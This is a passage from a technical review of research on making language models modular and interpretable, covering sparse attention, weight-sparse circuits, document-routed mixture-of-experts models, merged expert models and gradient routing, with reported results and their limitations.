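Swapping raised the memory needed for training by about half and made training much slower, even in these small networks. Liu and colleagues estimate that it takes a number of computations proportional to *nkL*, where *n* is the number of neurons in a layer, *k* the number of important neurons it tries to move, and *L* the number of layers. For the feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 small, with 3,072 in each of 12 layers and a *k* of 30, this gives about 1.1 million candidate swaps per round, each affecting a few thousand connections. That is little computation compared with training a language model, so this estimate alone is no reason to rule the method out.

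### Could one fine-tune a language model this way?

Liu and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether their method could divide a pretrained model into modules. They had tried it on one very small transformer, with two layers and a residual stream of 32 coordinates. The transformer learned to infer an unknown factor from an example in its input and multiply a number by it. They trained it from scratch, and two of their adjustments would cause problems in a pretrained model.

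The first is that all layers share the stream's coordinates. Feed-forward neurons can swap places freely within their layer, but moving a coordinate of the stream in one layer means moving it in all of them. A pretrained model with dozens of layers would need a single order of coordinates that suits every layer, and an order that puts related coordinates side by side for layer 3 may well scatter them for layer 30. Attention heads are restricted too, since neurons can only swap places within a head, and whole heads within a layer. Most of the shortening would then have to come from weakening long connections, which, unlike swapping, damages the model.

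The researchers also removed normalisation because it worked against the sparsity they wanted. This did no harm to a two-layer transformer that had never used normalisation. But a pretrained model has learned its weights with normalisation, so it would first have to relearn how to work without it, or somebody would have to adapt the method.

Liu and several colleagues applied the method to recurrent networks in 2023, and Nainani's later evaluation tested it only on digit classifiers and left transformers to future work, so neither answers the question about language models. The closest evidence comes from the clusterability experiments on GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, which penalise connections by the boundary they cross instead of by their length. Fine-tuning substantially changed the wiring of a pretrained model in those experiments, but its clusters were no more specialised than those of a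 control model. A distance penalty might do better, since it lets clusters form wherever the existing circuits keep the penalty lowest. But it would still not specify what each cluster should do, so several clusters could end up doing the same task, as happened with the three branches that all worked on the same sum.

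## Does making a pretrained model sparse make its structure readable?

The clusterability penalty treats connections inside a cluster differently from connections between clusters. A simpler method, which penalises all connections equally, has produced the clearest reorganisation of a pretrained language model so far. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) used such a penalty to remove more than 99% of the connections that attention makes between tokens, and their models still predicted text almost as well as before.

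### A gate on every attention edge

An attention edge connects a token *i* to a token *j* that *i* can draw on, either an earlier token or *i* itself. The head multiplies a query vector *qᵢ* by a key vector *kⱼ*, and the larger the product, the more information flows from *j* to *i*. Ordinary attention converts these products into positive shares that add up to 100%, so someone tracing the computation can't completely rule out any earlier token.

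Draye and colleagues put a gate on each edge:

gate*ᵢⱼ* = 1 with probability *σ*(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ*), and 0 otherwise,

where *σ* is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the product is 5, the gate opens 99.3% of the time, and if it is −5, it opens 0.7% of the time. The head multiplies each share by its gate, so a closed edge carries nothing at all. The gates have no weights of their own. The model learns to close them by adjusting the query and key weights it already has, and the same head can open an edge in one sentence and close it in another.

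The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of open edges, which serves as the penalty. In clusterability training, the designers choose the strength of the penalty and then find out how much worse the model predicts. Here they choose how much worse it may predict. Training minimises

expected open edges + *λ*(cross-entropy − *τ*),

where *τ* is the highest loss they accept, and it adjusts *λ* along the way. Suppose *τ* is 3.50. If the cross-entropy is 3.45, *λ* falls, so the edges count for more and training closes more of them. If the cross-entropy rises to 3.55, *λ* grows until the predictions recover. The researchers also added a term that keeps the sparse model's predictions close to those of the original.

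| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | all | LoRA, rank 400 |
| Length of texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Edges still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Time on one H100 chip | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, with perplexity about 2% higher for GPT-2 and 4% higher for OLMo. On a text of 64 tokens, a head has 2,080 possible edges, so 0.22% is about five edges. For most tokens, a typical head in the sparse GPT-2 reads nothing.

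Many of the closed edges were probably doing little before they were closed. In ordinary attention, a head's shares must add up to 100%, so a head with nothing useful to fetch still has to attend to something, and GPT-2's heads direct much of their attention to the first token. In the sparse model, attention to the first token is close to zero from the sixth layer on.

Like the comparison for GPT-2's maximum clusterability, this one uses the original models rather than control models, so sparsity may do more harm than the table shows.

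### Smaller circuits

Draye and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that account for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. In one task, the model sees a string of letters, then the same string without its last letter, and must supply the missing letter. The original GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads for this, and the sparse version needed nine. Most of the nine are recognisable induction heads, which copy whatever followed the current letter the first time it appeared. The other tasks included the exercise with John and Mary, choosing a later year, and completing a function's documentation. Across these tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges, though such figures always depend partly on the method used to extract a circuit.

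The reduction in edges is less surprising, because a model with more than 99% of its attention edges closed has few paths left for any circuit. The reduction in heads is better evidence of reorganisation, because the penalty is on the number of edges, so the remaining edges could have been spread over all the heads.

Sparse attention also makes it easier to trace how one concept leads to another. The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders, which replace the feed-forward layers with a large set of candidate concepts, on both versions of GPT-2. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence of the concepts for *large* on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. On average, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens to explain 90% of a link between two concepts, and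 analyzing one prompt took minutes instead of hours.

The short texts are an obvious limitation. In a preliminary test with texts of 8,192 tokens, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.2 1B on the same data, one with gates and one without. The sparse copy, with about 0.4% of its edges open, found a sentence hidden in a long text 91.9% of the time, and the dense copy did so 91.8% of the time. But they did not look for circuits in these models. They also acknowledge that they made only attention sparse. The feed-forward layers remain dense, and their neurons may be as hard to interpret as before.

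### Removing the weights themselves

Closing an attention edge removes a path between two tokens in one particular text but leaves all the model's weights in place. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead removed weights while training models from scratch on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept shrank gradually over the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a model has only a few connections, so it can take part in only some of the model's computations.

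The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models. The circuits also passed a keep-only test, and removing them badly damaged performance on their tasks.

Some of these circuits are small enough to read in full. To close a string in Python, a model must use the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and nine connections. One neuron in the first layer detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark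 the model predicts.

In another task, the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, and a second head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. The model should therefore close a very long nested list with only one bracket, because the length brings the average below the threshold. The sparse model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

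#### What it costs

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. Graphics chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone will train a leading model this way. In November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge. In the online comment *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the method's developers says the need for special pretraining is a downside, but the team accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

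The circuits may also look cleaner than they are. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But some nodes did a different job in the extracted circuit than in the full model. One node distinguished questions from statements only when the rest of the network was off. Drori attributes this to the extraction method, not to sparse training itself.

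#### Sparse factors for an existing model

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid the special pretraining by replacing a weight matrix *W* in an already trained model with a product *AB* of two sparse matrices. They choose the two matrices so that *AB* gives nearly the same outputs as *W* on a sample of text. Each unit between *A* and *B* reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others, so it can serve as part of a circuit.

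Replacing all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small with sparse versions let errors accumulate, giving a loss of 3.90. Fine-tuning only the nonzero entries then lowered the loss to 3.44. A model pretrained with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but training it took 2.9 billion tokens, compared with 21 million for the conversion. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were about equally compact. On the other two, removing the circuit harmed only the converted model, as expected if a model relies on its circuit.

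These models keep about a third of their weights, so they are much less sparse than those of Gao and colleagues. Yan and colleagues warn that the models' units can interact and may not each represent a single concept. Still, their result makes it doubtful that a readable model has to be sparse from the start.

### Can one read a single weight?

If having few connections makes a circuit readable, each connection may have a recognisable purpose. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* by setting one weight at a time to zero and recording where in a corpus the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, in the form of a Python function. According to one rule, the weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

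They tested each rule by switching the weight back on for part of the text:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss with the weight off − normal loss).

The inverse is the same quantity computed with the weight on only where the rule does *not* apply. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose the loss is 2.0000 with the weight on everywhere and 2.0010 with it off everywhere. If the loss is 2.0001 with the weight on only where the rule applies and 2.0009 with it on only where the rule doesn't, recovery is 0.9, the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. The researchers required a score of at least 0.75, on average and reliably, over ten samples of text the language model had not seen. They also rejected any rule that applied to more than half of all tokens.

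| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse one has about six times the share of readable weights, but nine out of ten of its nonzero weights still have no reliable rule. This is partly because the rules can only describe a few neighbouring tokens, so they can't express something like "inside an open string". Weights with a large effect on the loss had reliable rules more often, about a quarter of the time in the sparse models.

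A rule also describes when a weight matters but not what it does. But the method can reveal detail that studying neurons misses. For example, one neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and the rules for its nine input weights show that separate weights matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

### Sparsity limits the wiring but assigns no jobs

Sparse connections alone don't give a designer a module for medical knowledge. Two sparse models could predict equally well and have the same number of open edges, yet differ in how they handle medical terms. In one, a single head handles only medical terms. In the other, ten heads handle medical terms along with legal and cooking terms. The objective of Draye and colleagues gives both models the same score because it counts edges regardless of what they carry. Designers can therefore use it to limit the number of connections,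 but not to choose what each part of the model does.

Small circuits can still share parts. Induction heads copy letters and also belong to the known circuit for the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. In the string-closing circuit of Gao and colleagues, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The task uses nine of them, and the other 32 presumably serve other purposes. When the number of weights is fixed, sharing may even be better, since one neuron that serves two tasks can need fewer weights than two separate neurons.

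In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether sparse wiring simplifies what an image classifier does. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained vision transformers, then fine-tuned them to recover accuracy, and also fine-tuned a control model with all its weights. Zhang measured clustering by subtracting each network's normalised cut from that of shuffled copies. The difference grew from 0.27 in the dense model to 0.54 with 70% of weights removed and 1.03 with 90% removed, so the weights became more clustered.

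Pruning did not make the circuits simpler. The circuit for recognising one class of picture contained 15.0% of the nodes on average in the dense model, and 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more in the pruned models. The proportion of each circuit that nearly all classes shared hardly changed at 70% sparsity and rose by about 11% at 90% sparsity. The pruned circuits did hold three to nine times fewer weights, but only because Zhang had removed weights throughout the model.

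Two differences may explain why this result seems to conflict with those on language models. Zhang pruned the weights by a fixed rule and then trained for accuracy alone. Draye and colleagues kept pushing for sparsity throughout a long training run, and Gao and colleagues likewise kept their limit on weights in place, so their models had more opportunity to learn a simpler way of doing the task. Zhang's networks also kept at least a tenth of their weights, a hundred times the share in the sparsest Python models. Whichever difference matters more, a designer can't assume that making the weights sparser will make the circuits simpler.

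The self-adjusting constraint could still help designers get the structure they intend. They could penalize only the connections that cross a boundary they choose, and let *λ* adjust to keep the loss near a target. This would show how much separation a model can achieve at a known loss, which the clusterability experiments on language models left unclear.

### Does a sparse copy explain the original?

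Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the original and sparse GPT-2 on two tasks and found that 40% to 50% were the same. Of the individual attention edges, 5% to 10% were the same, compared with 2% to 5% when heads were matched at random. This is good evidence that training reorganised the model and didn't just trim it, so the sparse circuit is a poor guide to the original. The researchers accept this because they want a simpler circuit and aren't trying to preserve the original.

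A head that appears in both circuits may still do different things in each. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% of GPT-2's feed-forward neurons without retraining. All 26 heads of the John and Mary circuit were still there, but the heads that should supply the right name now attended to the wrong person, and accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%. This is an extreme case because their model was badly damaged in general, unlike the sparse models of Draye and colleagues.

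Two networks can also compute nearly the same thing without having matching parts. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories in which only eight of the 8,192 neurons in a layer can be active at once. Its neurons were much easier to describe than those of a dense model with the same loss. Given only a description of a neuron, a language model predicted whether it would be active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for the dense model. When they trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron became a mixture of about 150 sparse neurons. Someone who understood every neuron in the sparse layer would still need a mapping between the two layers to say anything about the dense one.

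Gao and colleagues tried to learn such a translation. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a "bridge" before every attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse. Three additional terms in the objective tie the two models together:

1. Each encoder and decoder should predict the other model's activations accurately.
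2. If a computation starts in the dense model and crosses into the sparse one, the final prediction should match the dense model's.
3. The same should hold for a computation that starts in the sparse model and crosses into the dense one.

With *L* layers, there are 2*ᴸ* ways to mix the two models, so the researchers trained only on computations that cross over once.

The researchers tested the bridges on a dense model with four layers. In the sparse model, they found the channel that records which kind of quotation mark opened a string, changed it from double to single, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. This also had the expected effect on the dense model, but a weaker one.

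The dense model evidently represents these two facts in a form that the bridge can translate. But it might compute them in a completely different way from the sparse model, and changing a signal after the model has computed it can't rule this out. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary and suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as requests that a model should refuse. This would require far fewer resources than explaining a leading model in full.

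A simpler option for sparse attention is to use the copy in place of the original. The copy predicts almost as well, and with the researchers' own software its attention runs nearly as efficiently as the standard version. What the original did would then no longer matter. But Draye and colleagues made base models sparse, and they leave combining their method with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to future work. Anyone who made a finished assistant sparse would have to check whether the copy still refuses what the original refused.

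## Can a trained model be reorganised into experts with separate jobs?

Sparsity limits a model's connections, but training still determines what each part does. Designers have more influence over this in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, because the router selects which experts process a text and therefore which experts learn from it. As we saw, the experts of an ordinary MoE don't divide the work neatly by subject, but a different routing rule can change that. Wang and colleagues trained their model EMO with such a rule. They also tried introducing the rule only in the last stage of training, so their work is the most direct comparison so far of early and late attempts to make a model modular.

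### One pool of experts per document

The rule relies on the fact that the words of one document usually share a subject, so the boundaries between documents can replace subject labels. For each document, the method averages the router's probabilities over all tokens and puts the *d* experts with the highest averages into a pool. Every token in the document must then choose its experts from this pool. The router's probability *pᵢ* for an expert *i* becomes

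*p̂ᵢ* = *pᵢ* / Σ *pⱼ* over the experts *j* in the pool,

and experts outside the pool get zero.

Suppose a layer has four experts, each token uses one of them, and the pool has room for two. A medical document contains the words "the patient recovered".

| Token | A | B | C | D | Standard choice | Choice from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | D | B |
| patient | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | A | A |
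| recovered | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | A | A |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.22 | | |

A standard router sends "the" to D, which may process articles in every kind of text. Under the new rule, A and B form the pool, and "the" goes to B with a probability of 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67. In a contract, "the" would probably go to a different expert. No single expert can therefore handle articles for the whole corpus, and A and B must learn everything medical text requires, including its grammar.

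The usual penalty on uneven routing conflicts with this rule because, in small batches, it spreads each subject over many experts. Wang and colleagues found that training became unstable. They solved this by measuring each expert's use across the many documents that different chips process at the same time. The router can then send medical documents only to experts A and B, as long as it sends other documents to C and D.

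The size of the pool matters too. In one trial, a model trained on 130 billion tokens, always with pools of 32 experts, scored 36.6% on MMLU's exam questions with 32 experts available, but only 33.6% with all 128 and 29.6% with eight. Wang and colleagues therefore chose a random pool size for each training document, from eight experts to all 128. Scores rose to 37.0% with 32 experts, 38.1% with 128 and 33.7% with eight.

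### Keeping a quarter of the experts

The final EMO model has 14 billion weights and uses about one billion per token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one shared expert, and eight are active at a time. The researchers trained it on a trillion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of annealing, a last stage in which the learning rate gradually falls. As a control, they trained a standard MoE with the same architecture on the same data. With all experts available, EMO scored 42.8% on MMLU and the control scored 42.4%. On four other sets of tests, EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the control, so the rule slightly lowers performance.

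For the keep-only test, Wang and colleagues ran sample questions from one subject through the model, ranked the experts by their average routing probability, and deleted all but the top ones. With 25% of the experts left, EMO lost about one percentage point and the standard MoE about 10. With 12.5% left, they lost about three and 15 points. The choice of experts matters, since accuracy soon fell to chance level when the researchers kept random ones. A single prompt with a few worked examples was enough to choose them well.

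These averages leave out MMLU's "other" category, which collects questions that fit no particular subject. In the trial with 130 billion tokens, small groups of EMO's experts did worse on this category than small models trained from scratch. The researchers take this as a sign that abilities are localised in EMO, since no small group should then be good at everything. That is reasonable, but it also means the good results apply only to tasks with a recognisable subject.

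The groups seem to follow subjects. When the researchers clustered tokens by the experts that processed them, the standard MoE's clusters followed the surface patterns described earlier. EMO's clusters included health, US politics, and reviews of films and books. One of its clusters contained only the first token of each document, where there isn't yet enough text to identify the subject. The researchers also compared average expert use across 24 kinds of web page. For most pairs of page types, the similarity was above 0.6 in the standard MoE and below 0.4 in EMO, although the early layers of both models showed little division by subject.

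Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer could switch off EMO's experts for gambling or biomedicine, but they did not test removing only those experts. Their results from keeping only a selected group can't replace that test, because a small group may be enough to answer medical questions even if the remaining experts can answer many of them too. Pool sizes are drawn evenly between eight and 127 routed experts, so the average pool contains more than half of the experts. A medical document could therefore train many experts outside the group that a developer would later select as medical.

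### The same rule at the end of training

For the late version, the researchers took a standard MoE already trained on a trillion tokens and applied the document rule only during the 50 billion tokens of annealing, which is less than 5% of the total training. The table shows accuracy on MMLU without subject-specific fine-tuning.

| Experts kept | Standard MoE | Rule during annealing only | Rule throughout (EMO) |
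|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | | 32.1% | 36.1% |
| 16 | about 27% | 35.4% | 39.9% |
| 32 | about 32% | 38.8% | 41.4% |
| 64 | | 41.3% | 42.5% |
| 128 | 42.4% | 42.3% | 42.8% |

The two approximate figures are the standard model's full score minus the reported losses of 10 and 15 points. They are approximate because those losses are rounded and also cover a harder version of the exam. Guessing would score 25%.

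If these figures are roughly right, then with 16 or 32 experts the late version achieved about two thirds of EMO's advantage over the standard model, and the full model lost almost nothing. The standard MoE is a good control because it was annealed for just as long without the rule. This is better evidence for late reorganisation than the clusterability experiments provided.

Starting early still helped, especially for small groups. EMO beat the late version by 1.2 points with 64 experts and by 4.5 points with 16. Fine-tuning each group on its subject reduced the difference a little, from 2.6 to 1.8 points with 32 experts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, neither version was consistently better, though before fine-tuning neither solved more than about one problem in eight.

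It is unclear how far this result extends to ordinary fine-tuning. Fifty billion tokens is far more text than most fine-tuning runs use, and annealing is more like the end of pretraining than like training an assistant. The model also had experts from the start, whereas a dense model would first need to be divided into them. Wang and colleagues report signs of modularity in the late version, but they analysed the subjects of the clusters only in EMO, so the late version's groups may follow subjects less closely. They tried only one length of annealing, so a longer run might have caught up.

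In both versions, the designers decided that each document should use few experts, but they didn't decide which experts should handle which subjects. The alternative is to assign subjects to experts in advance.

### Experts trained on assigned subjects

Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, made three copies of the dense model Llama-2 7B and trained one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia, using between 42 and 210 billion tokens per copy. The mathematics copy improved from 14.7% to 39.5% on GSM8K, but fell from 58.5% to 37.1% on trivia questions. The researchers then combined the three copies with the original model, using the four feed-forward networks in each layer as four experts and averaging the attention layers and all other weights. They trained the combined model, with a new router, on 80 billion tokens from all the subjects.

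That last stage makes the parts work together, but it also weakens the designers' control. Any expert can now learn from any subject the router sends it, and a penalty encourages the router to use all four experts equally. Even if the expert that began with mathematics still handles most of the mathematics, the others may have learned some too.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this stage. It starts from a model trained on public data and assumes that several organisations have private data they won't share. Each organisation copies the feed-forward networks and trains only this copy and the router row that determines when to use it. The public feed-forward networks and the attention layers stay frozen. Because every new expert learns to work beside the same frozen model, the experts also work together fairly well when combined. With experts for seven kinds of text, including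 news, code and academic papers, the combined model improved on the public one by 41% on average across 31 tests.

With this design, deleting an organisation's expert and its router row leaves exactly the weights that would exist if the organisation had never taken part, provided nothing else was trained on its data. Nobody has to run an ablation to confirm this. A penalty on connections can't give the same guarantee. An optional extra step weakens the guarantee slightly, because it tunes the whole router on public texts chosen for their similarity to the private ones, so the private data has a small effect on the other rows.

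However, the guarantee applies to data and doesn't extend to abilities. If the public model already knows some biology, deleting an expert trained on private biology papers won't remove that knowledge, because FlexOlmo adds modules to a trained model and leaves its existing circuits unchanged. The guarantee is enough for a company that has to honour a licence, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to isolate dangerous knowledge that the model picked up in pretraining.

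### When training has to change the shared layers

FlexOlmo's experts learned by predicting text. *Train Separately, Merge Together* extends the approach to the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, where freezing the shared layers did not work. The researchers began with a finished assistant of 7 billion weights and trained new experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, each beside a frozen expert taken from the original model.

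To use tools, a model has to write function calls in a special format with new tokens. When the researchers froze the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, and the model's final output matrix, the tool expert scored 20.3, hardly better than the 19.6 of a model with no tool training. With both trainable, it scored 46.4. Reinforcement learning on mathematics needed even more freedom. With the shared layers frozen, the reward did not rise at all during training. The researchers therefore trained in three steps:

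1. While an expert learns from large amounts of text in its subject, all shared layers stay frozen.
2. While it learns from example answers, the embeddings and output matrix can change as well.
3. During reinforcement learning, which only the mathematics and code experts receive, all the shared layers can change, including attention.

Combining the experts involves averaging the different versions of the shared layers and training a new router on a small sample of examples from every subject. The combined model scored 49.1 overall, compared with 46.7 for Branch-Train-MiX and 50.5 for a dense model retrained on everything.

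For isolation, the third step is a problem. If *θ* stands for the original attention weights and *Δ* for the change that one subject's training made to them, averaging over the four subjects gives

shared attention = *θ* + (*Δ*(mathematics) + *Δ*(code)) / 4,

since training on tool use and safety left attention alone. Deleting the mathematics expert removes its feed-forward networks but leaves a quarter of *Δ*(mathematics) behind in layers that every subject uses. The developers could remove this remainder by averaging again without the mathematics run, provided they have kept the separate versions. Somebody who has only the combined model can't do so.

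How much this matters in practice depends on how much those changes contribute to the model's ability. The researchers added the experts one at a time, which gives some indication of that contribution.

| Experts in the model | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| + mathematics | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 |
| + code | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
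| + tool use | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
| + safety | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

Most abilities appear when their own expert is added, with little effect on the others. Replacing the code expert with a better one likewise raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed no other score by more than two. But more than half of the total improvement in safety, 23.6 of 42.7 points, came before the model had a safety expert. This is probably because the researchers mixed general conversation data into every expert's training to preserve its other abilities, and those data also taught safety. A mathematics expert trained only on example answers from mathematics scored 43.2 on safety, while one trained with the general data added scored 72.7.

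The experts also depend on one another in the finished model, which normally runs all five on every token and uses the router only to weight them. With four experts per token, the model scored nearly as well. With two, its mathematics score fell from 56.2 to 23.4, although the original and mathematics experts had reached 55.8 as a separate pair. The router may have picked the wrong two, since it learned to weight the experts for a model that uses more. A proper keep-only test would fix the pair in advance. Without that test, the experts' success before merging doesn't show that they can still work alone afterwards.

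### Four experts modelled on the brain

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) divide all of a pretrained model's processing among experts with assigned jobs, whereas adding experts to an intact model leaves its old circuits in one place. They chose four jobs that neuroscientists associate with distinct brain networks: language, logic, social reasoning, and knowledge of the world. They made four copies of every block (an attention layer and its feed-forward layer) and added a router that sends each token to one of the copies. The copies start out identical, so any differences between them must come from training.

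The training had three stages. In the first, the researchers trained the experts on 3,055 worked answers to questions in mathematics, social reasoning, general knowledge and similar areas. The language model GPT-4o had labelled each sentence of these answers with one of the four jobs. The labels determined which expert processed each token, so a sentence with a calculation trained the logic expert and a sentence about somebody's feelings trained the social expert. In the second stage, the researchers froze the experts and trained only the router on the same answers. In the third, they dropped the labels and trained everything on 939,000 ordinary assistant examples. All three stages trained the model only to predict the next token.

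In the version based on Llama-3.2-1B, the router's choices hardly changed from beginning to end, although the third stage used about 300 times as many examples as the first and nothing in it protected the division. Similarly, in image classifiers, boundaries present in the initial weights tended to survive training. A little labelled data can apparently have a lasting effect if it comes before the bulk of the fine-tuning.

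The researchers then removed one expert at a time. Removing the logic expert sharply reduced accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. Removing the language expert harmed almost every task, as expected, because the early layers send most tokens to it whatever the subject. On a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, several experts contributed to the same task.

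These ablations suggest that the copies do their intended jobs, but they lack a control. AlKhamissi and colleagues trained a control model with the same four copies and the same data but without the staged training. They compared its overall performance but report the subject-by-subject ablations only for the specialised models. Removing whichever copy processes most of the mathematical tokens would probably harm mathematics in the control model too, so it would be more informative to compare how much the removal harms other subjects in each model.

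The researchers also applied tests that neuroscientists use to locate brain networks, looking for the neurons that respond most strongly to one kind of material. Neurons that respond to demanding problems were mostly in the logic expert. Neurons that respond to language were in the language expert in early layers, but in the world expert in later layers. The test for social reasoning, which uses only ten pairs of examples, did not clearly pick out the social expert.

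In accuracy, specialisation mostly made up for a loss that the division had caused:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | Mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, dense | 36.8% | 29.7% | 30.4% |
| four copies, no assigned jobs | 30.5% | 27.1% | 27.4% |
| four copies, assigned jobs | 34.7% | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, dense | 58.0% | 48.6% | 44.1% |
| four copies, no assigned jobs | 51.6% | 45.2% | 42.2% |
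| four copies, assigned jobs | 57.2% | 45.4% | 42.0% |

All of these models had the same amount of training data. The specialised models clearly beat the unspecialised copies on GSM8K and, at the smaller size, on the other two tests. They don't generally beat the dense models, even though they store four versions of every block. At the larger size, the dense model scores about three points higher on MMLU.

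#### Does each expert need its own attention?

Standard MoE models have separate feed-forward networks but share their attention layers, so copying whole blocks is unusual. AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried the standard design, which produced the intended specialists in Llama-3.2-1B but not in Llama-3.2-3B or a different model with 1.7 billion weights. Two smaller models specialised only partly and often sent tokens to the language expert regardless of subject.

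Together with the flat reward curve in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, this suggests that attention is a weak point for anyone who wants to assign jobs late. Experts can specialise with shared attention, as EMO's do in a model of 14 billion weights. But EMO's attention layers and experts had a trillion tokens in which to adapt to each other, whereas the first stage here used about three thousand examples. Nobody has tested the brain-inspired method on a model larger than 3 billion weights, so it is unclear whether separate attention would be enough at the size of a leading model.

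Adding small experts avoids copying blocks. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) describes a design for multimodal models with seven brain networks. Each network gets its own pair of small matrices, much as in LoRA, and reinforcement learning trains each pair only on questions that mainly involve its network. These experts then go into a single model. Like FlexOlmo, this approach adds experts alongside existing components, so removing an expert wouldn't remove the underlying model's original abilities.

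A related drawback of copying is that the three experts besides the logic expert also began as complete copies of blocks that could already do some mathematics. Removing the logic expert shows that the others don't do its job well now, but they may still contain much of the original machinery for it. Training the model briefly on mathematics after removing its logic expert would show how quickly the ability returns. AlKhamissi and colleagues don't report such a test.

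## Can training control which part of a network learns what?

What an expert learns in a mixture-of-experts model depends on which texts it processes. Gradient routing lets designers choose which parts of the network learn from a text, even when other parts help process it. The method works well when designers use it from the start of pretraining, but there is less evidence that it works on existing models.

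### Masking the backward pass

Training computes gradients backwards, from the error in a prediction to the earlier parts of the network. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply these gradients by a mask. For a part *v* whose output other parts *u* read, they compute

gradient at *v* = Σ *α* × (gradient at *u*) × (effect of *v* on *u*), summed over all such *u*.

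The designers set a number, *α*, for each connection and each training example. If every *α* is 1, this is ordinary training. If an *α* is 0, no correction from that example passes back through that connection. The forward pass, in which the network makes its prediction, is the same whatever the value of *α*.

Suppose a network has a left module for arithmetic and a right module for French, each with one neuron. Each neuron multiplies the input by a weight *w* and then by a second weight *v*, and the network adds the two results. Both *w*s start at 0.5 and both *v*s at 1, so an input of 1 gives an output of 1. This input represents an arithmetic problem whose answer is 2, so all four weights should grow. The table shows one training step with a learning rate of 0.1, using half the squared error as the loss.

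| Weight | Before | Ordinary training | Mask on the right neuron's output | Mask on the right module's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left *w* | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| left *v* | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| right *w* | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| right *v* | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

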